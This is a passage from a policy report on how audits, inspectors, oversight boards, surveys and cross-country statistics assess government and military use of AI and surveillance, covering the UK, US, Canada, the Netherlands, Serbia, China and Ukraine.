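| Serbia's cameras | Rights groups, journalists and the commissioner | Two draft laws | Expansion of the camera network |

The Dutch response was the clearest, because a minister closed the unit and the investigators published their conclusions. Britain and France produced better technical evidence, but their governments could continue the programmes after an unfavourable finding, as neither a bias study nor a high rate of false alerts obliges a minister to end one.

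Civilian oversight did operate in Serbia, where the commissioner used the available powers and public protest twice defeated a bill. But while Essex lists its deployments and alerts, and the French committee counted errors, Serbians have no comparable official record of what the cameras do. The public therefore had no means of checking whether the ministry complied after its legal defeat.

Governments in all four countries also responded by seeking new legal powers or rules. Britain's Home Office consulted on a framework for face recognition, the Dutch and French governments proposed legislation, and Serbia drafted its two bills. A law can strengthen oversight if it names permitted uses and an end date, as France's did, but it can also legalise a practice that a regulator has just questioned. The ICO accepted that more specific rules could help British police, but insisted that these rules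 add to data protection law rather than replace it.

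## Inspections, surveys and cross-country statistics

Official inspectors can examine systems that no journalist has exposed, and many can read secret records. Surveys and international statistics cover more people and countries but give much less detail about each system.

### Who inspects British military AI

In November 2026 the UK defence ministry's reply to a freedom of information request showed that it keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces. In April the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) had told parliament that officials may use approved tools, such as large language models, to help draft policy and legislation, but remain responsible for the result. Without a central record, ministers would struggle to tell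 parliament how many defence policies a language model helped to write.

This is weak evidence about defence in particular, because civilian ministries may not keep such a record either. Sending the same request to every department would test that.

Overton (2026), *Britain's military AI revolution*, published by the London charity Action on Armed Violence, warns that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control at risk. The secrecy also limits the review itself, because Overton has no right to see classified systems. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, published by the campaign group Drone Wars, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence has replaced its AI ethics advisory panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", and that ministers exempted the ministry's rapid AI unit, Taskforce RAID, from standard financial and procedural controls.

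The new group may still include ethicists, so little can be concluded from its name. The old panel advised on military AI, and replacing it does not directly reduce a civilian regulator's powers. Losing the panel would matter if a police force later adopted one of the systems, because perhaps no one outside the ministry would have questioned the system's purpose while developers could still change it.

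The UK Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI published their own account, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They have access to far more than Overton does, but they are reporting on their own organisation. The National Audit Office reports to parliament and has a legal right to see most departmental records, so it could combine access with independence.

### An audit of the Pentagon's own checks

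On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. GAO interviewed officials, read internal documents and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. These answers do not represent the whole department, which had 378 reported uses of AI by February 2026.

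The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's audit. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meetings but has no charter, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

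The office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, short of the 2023 staffing plan. This is a loss of staff only if more of those posts were once filled. Until August 2025 the office's head reported directly to the deputy defence secretary. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing new technology.

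The Pentagon also gave its responsible AI division two jobs that can conflict. Officials told GAO that the division was to build trust through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". A board that judges its own projects faces the same conflict, though here it is on a smaller scale and involves no civilian projects.

An Air Force respondent said that companies were not transparent about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. If the Air Force cannot see how a supplier trained a model, a civilian regulator that inherits the system will probably learn even less.

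The council stopped meeting under President Biden, months before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, so the plan did not cause the meetings to stop. The cause of the staff shortage is less clear. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring, but the Pentagon could have restructured in the same way under a separate strategy. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage.

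GAO can also examine civilian and security agencies together. One GAO audit reviewed 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon, the homeland security department, the government's central purchasing agency and the veterans department, which runs hospitals. GAO recommended that all four systematically record what they learn from buying AI so that other agencies can use it, and all four agreed. The audit supports the argument that joint review can find shared problems, but it did not need a joint roadmap.

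An earlier GAO audit compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations. It left out the Pentagon because GAO had recently reported on that department separately, so it cannot show whether the Pentagon keeps better or worse records than civilian agencies such as the health department.

### Canada and the Netherlands

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) may be the best-placed inspector for an AI model shared by several agencies. By law it can examine national security work in any federal department and read classified material other than cabinet secrets. It could examine how both the armed forces and the border agency use the same model, but not a health department's ordinary use of it. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* has that broad scope, but NSIRA still listed it as in progress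 in mid-2026, with no findings.

The Netherlands Court of Audit put the same questions to civilian and police bodies in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), which covered fields from benefits to policing. Three of the algorithms met all its basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. None of the nine belonged to the armed forces, so the audit shows that civilian checks often fail without any military connection.

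In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations which AI systems they used or were developing. They reported 433, of which about 5% were in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Because the organisations reported their own systems, the true number may be higher.

| Inspection | Access | Main finding | Civilian AI included? |
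|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the UK defence ministry, 2026 | The ministry's reply | No central record of AI use in policy documents | No |
| Overton, 2026 | No right to classified records | Secrecy and weak safeguards | No |
| GAO on responsible AI, 2026 | Internal documents, interviews and a survey | Idle council and unfilled posts | No |
| NSIRA | Classified records | None published by mid-2026 | Only for national security work |
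| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | The agencies' systems and records | Six of nine algorithms failed | Yes, together with the police |

### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. It should have five members from both parties. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. In January 2025 President Trump removed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already planning to leave, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican.

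The board needs three members to do business. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, it cannot open or close projects with fewer, although its staff can continue work it had already approved. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc said that Williams, who works part-time, can issue a statement in her own name but not a report from the board. The most advanced project at the time was about biometrics in aviation security, which is close to the AI systems that border agencies use.

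The board's staff have continued to publish, reporting in 2026 that Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, remained one of the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. They also reported that reforms since 2023 had helped privacy. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the report as the work of a board that Trump had illegally emptied, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

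PCLOB has lost members, powers and protection from dismissal, but its staff can still criticise a security agency. Its *Events and Press* page lists a later report which found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and clarity and does little to direct resources. However, a report that no bipartisan board has approved is easier for either party to dismiss.

The courts have not restored the board. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence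 of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) was still urging the court to protect the board.

A combined roadmap cannot explain the dismissals, because Trump made them six months before publishing the AI Action Plan. The trade commission case also suggests a different cause, since that commission protects consumers and competition, and the dispute is about how far a president controls any independent agency.

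The loss still affects how well the United States can check AI under its combined plan. The board helps check the agencies under the director of national intelligence, who also leads Trump's new AI task force. It is also part of the safeguards for personal data that European companies send to the United States, so its weakness affects ordinary commercial data too. Anyone who compared American oversight in 2024 and 2026 would see a clear decline and might wrongly attribute it to the plan.

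### What researchers and the public accept

Surveys can show whether the people who build or live with AI accept its use for security, but the answers depend heavily on what the question describes.

Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked whether respondents supported other researchers working on various military uses of AI. More than half strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer opposed work on military logistics. Only about one in six of the researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

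Around the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in the United States about working on Pentagon-funded projects. About three-quarters were positive or neutral. The two results are compatible because a "Pentagon-funded project" may be a hospital tool rather than a lethal autonomous weapon. Neither survey asked about a base model shared by civilian services and the army, as South Korea plans. Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, events that may have changed opinions in either direction.

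*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners about AI in military, cybersecurity and intelligence work and in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. These practitioners know the systems better than the public does, but they cannot represent the patients or benefit claimants whose services might use the same model as the army.

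The British public appears to accept some security uses of AI while wanting strong regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They asked separately about the benefits of each use and concerns about it. About nine in ten respondents saw benefits in police face recognition, but 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

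In Ukraine, about 40% of respondents to a September 2025 survey reportedly expected AI to improve public administration. That figure does not show whether they thought the Security Service should help to classify civilian systems by risk. Usage figures do not measure consent either, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still want the right to challenge an automated benefit decision. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 42% of adults used AI tools in 2025, and 70% of children aged 10 to 17 had used them at some point.

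### Counting surveillance by type of regime

Researchers have tried to compare security AI across countries by counting which ones use it. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein, a political scientist writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined 176 countries. He drew on news reports, company documents, government websites and academic work, and found that at least 75 countries used at least one of "safe city" platforms, face recognition and "smart policing" software.

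Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold some form of contested election, and 37% of closed autocracies. The differences could arise partly because rich countries can buy more technology and partly because of selection bias in news reports.

Feldstein also found AI surveillance in 40 of the 50 countries that spend most on their armed forces (80%), compared with 43% of all countries in the index. Large countries spend more on both armies and police technology whether or not they plan them together, so this gap may not be an effect of combined roadmaps.

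The index records only whether a country uses each kind of technology, so a single trial counts the same as a national network. Feldstein deliberately did not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses. A 2022 update added social media monitoring and counted 97 of 179 countries as users, but part of the increase must come from the wider definition. Both editions can show that a government uses face recognition, but not whether a regulator can inspect it.

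Indexes of "AI readiness" have a similar limit. Ukraine's digital ministry reports that the country rose from 54th to 41st in the *Government AI Readiness Index* of the consultancy Oxford Insights between 2024 and 2025. It did so without an AI law or an AI regulator. Ukraine also came first in the United Nations' 2024 index of online participation in government, yet the June 2026 consultation on its AI strategy drew one respondent. A good rank shows that a country has the means to consult people, but not that people use them or that officials act on the replies.

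### Police data and AI companies in China

The strongest statistical evidence of a link between security contracts and civilian products comes from China. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies face recognition companies that won police contracts. Police departments with many surveillance cameras could give a company more video for training than departments with few.

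The economists compared companies' software output before and after a government contract, and compared contracts that came with a lot of data with those that came with little. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to produce substantially more commercial software. Both groups had government contracts, which helps to rule out the explanation that any such contract makes a company grow. The economists argue that companies could reuse the data and the trained algorithms for private customers.

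In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao matched government purchases with reports of protests across China and found that local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest. Areas that had bought more then had less unrest. Because police might buy cameras where they expect trouble, the economists also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no direct link to police budgets. Weather that usually encouraged protest had less effect where the authorities had already bought the technology. The companies that won the contracts produced more software for both government and private customers and were more likely to export.

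The commercial result could apply in other countries, such as South Korea or Ukraine, because trained models can be reused there too, but how far it applies depends on the contract. Britain's health service forbids Palantir to use patient data for its own purposes, which should block the reuse of data that the economists describe. The public description of Ukraine's battlefield data agreement mentions no limit on civilian sales, so a company there might gain as the Chinese companies did.

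The political result is less likely to apply. Chinese police do not face an independent court, an opposition in parliament or a data protection authority that can publicly reject their plans. In Serbia, protest twice helped to defeat a bill on biometric surveillance, the opposite of what happened in the Chinese data. Türkiye, where courts and journalists are more constrained than in Serbia, may be closer to China, but it still holds contested elections. The Chinese data also cover protests, software and exports, none of which shows whether a civilian regulator lost information or staff.

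A third paper by the four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), covers other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. The economists found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This finding comes closest to measuring weaker oversight, but a government already dismantling its courts may buy surveillance AI for the same reason, so the purchases may not have caused the decline.

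### The missing comparison

None of these audits, surveys or statistical studies compares civilian oversight before and after a government adopted a combined roadmap. Such a comparison would be difficult now, because few governments have combined roadmaps and most of those are recent.

The study would need yearly figures for each of the four ways oversight can weaken, from several years before the roadmap to several years after it.

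| Measure | Figures for each year | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public AI systems that the regulator may examine, and systems that became exempt | Registers, statutes and ministry inventories |
| Information | Requests to agencies and suppliers, refusals, delays and the reasons given | The regulator's own files |
| Independence | Appointments, early dismissals and instructions from a steering board | Official gazettes and board minutes |
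| Resources | Staff and budget for every 100 systems | Budgets and annual reports |

A study of how combined roadmaps affect civilian oversight would also need to include countries without one. Suppose a regulator's staff falls from ten to six for every 100 AI systems after a combined roadmap is adopted, while a regulator in a similar country without one goes from ten to seven. The spread of AI could account for a fall of three, so the roadmap could explain only the remaining one. Researchers would also have to record changes of government, new AI laws and wars, since each could affect the two countries differently.

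The small number of countries limits what such a study can prove. If only one country in ten had a combined roadmap, it would have a one in ten chance of suffering the largest loss of civilian oversight even if the roadmap had no effect. If three of the ten had combined roadmaps, the chance of those three suffering the three largest losses would be only one in 120. That result would be much stronger evidence, but real data are unlikely to show such a clear pattern.

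Comparing ministries within one country would avoid some of these problems, because they share the same president, parliament and law. South Korea's health ministry plans to adapt the same base model as the defence ministry, while other ministries may buy commercial models. Researchers could check whether the data protection authority has more trouble getting documents from the health ministry than from the others, although the health ministry might refuse more requests anyway because health data are unusually sensitive. The defence version is due by the end of 2027, which leaves about a year to collect figures from before its introduction.

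Ukraine has a similar opportunity before its Cabinet approves the strategy. The parliamentary human rights commissioner could publish how many requests about AI systems the office sent in 2026, how many were answered, and how many staff worked on them. Researchers could then compare ministries that work closely with the security bodies to those that don't.
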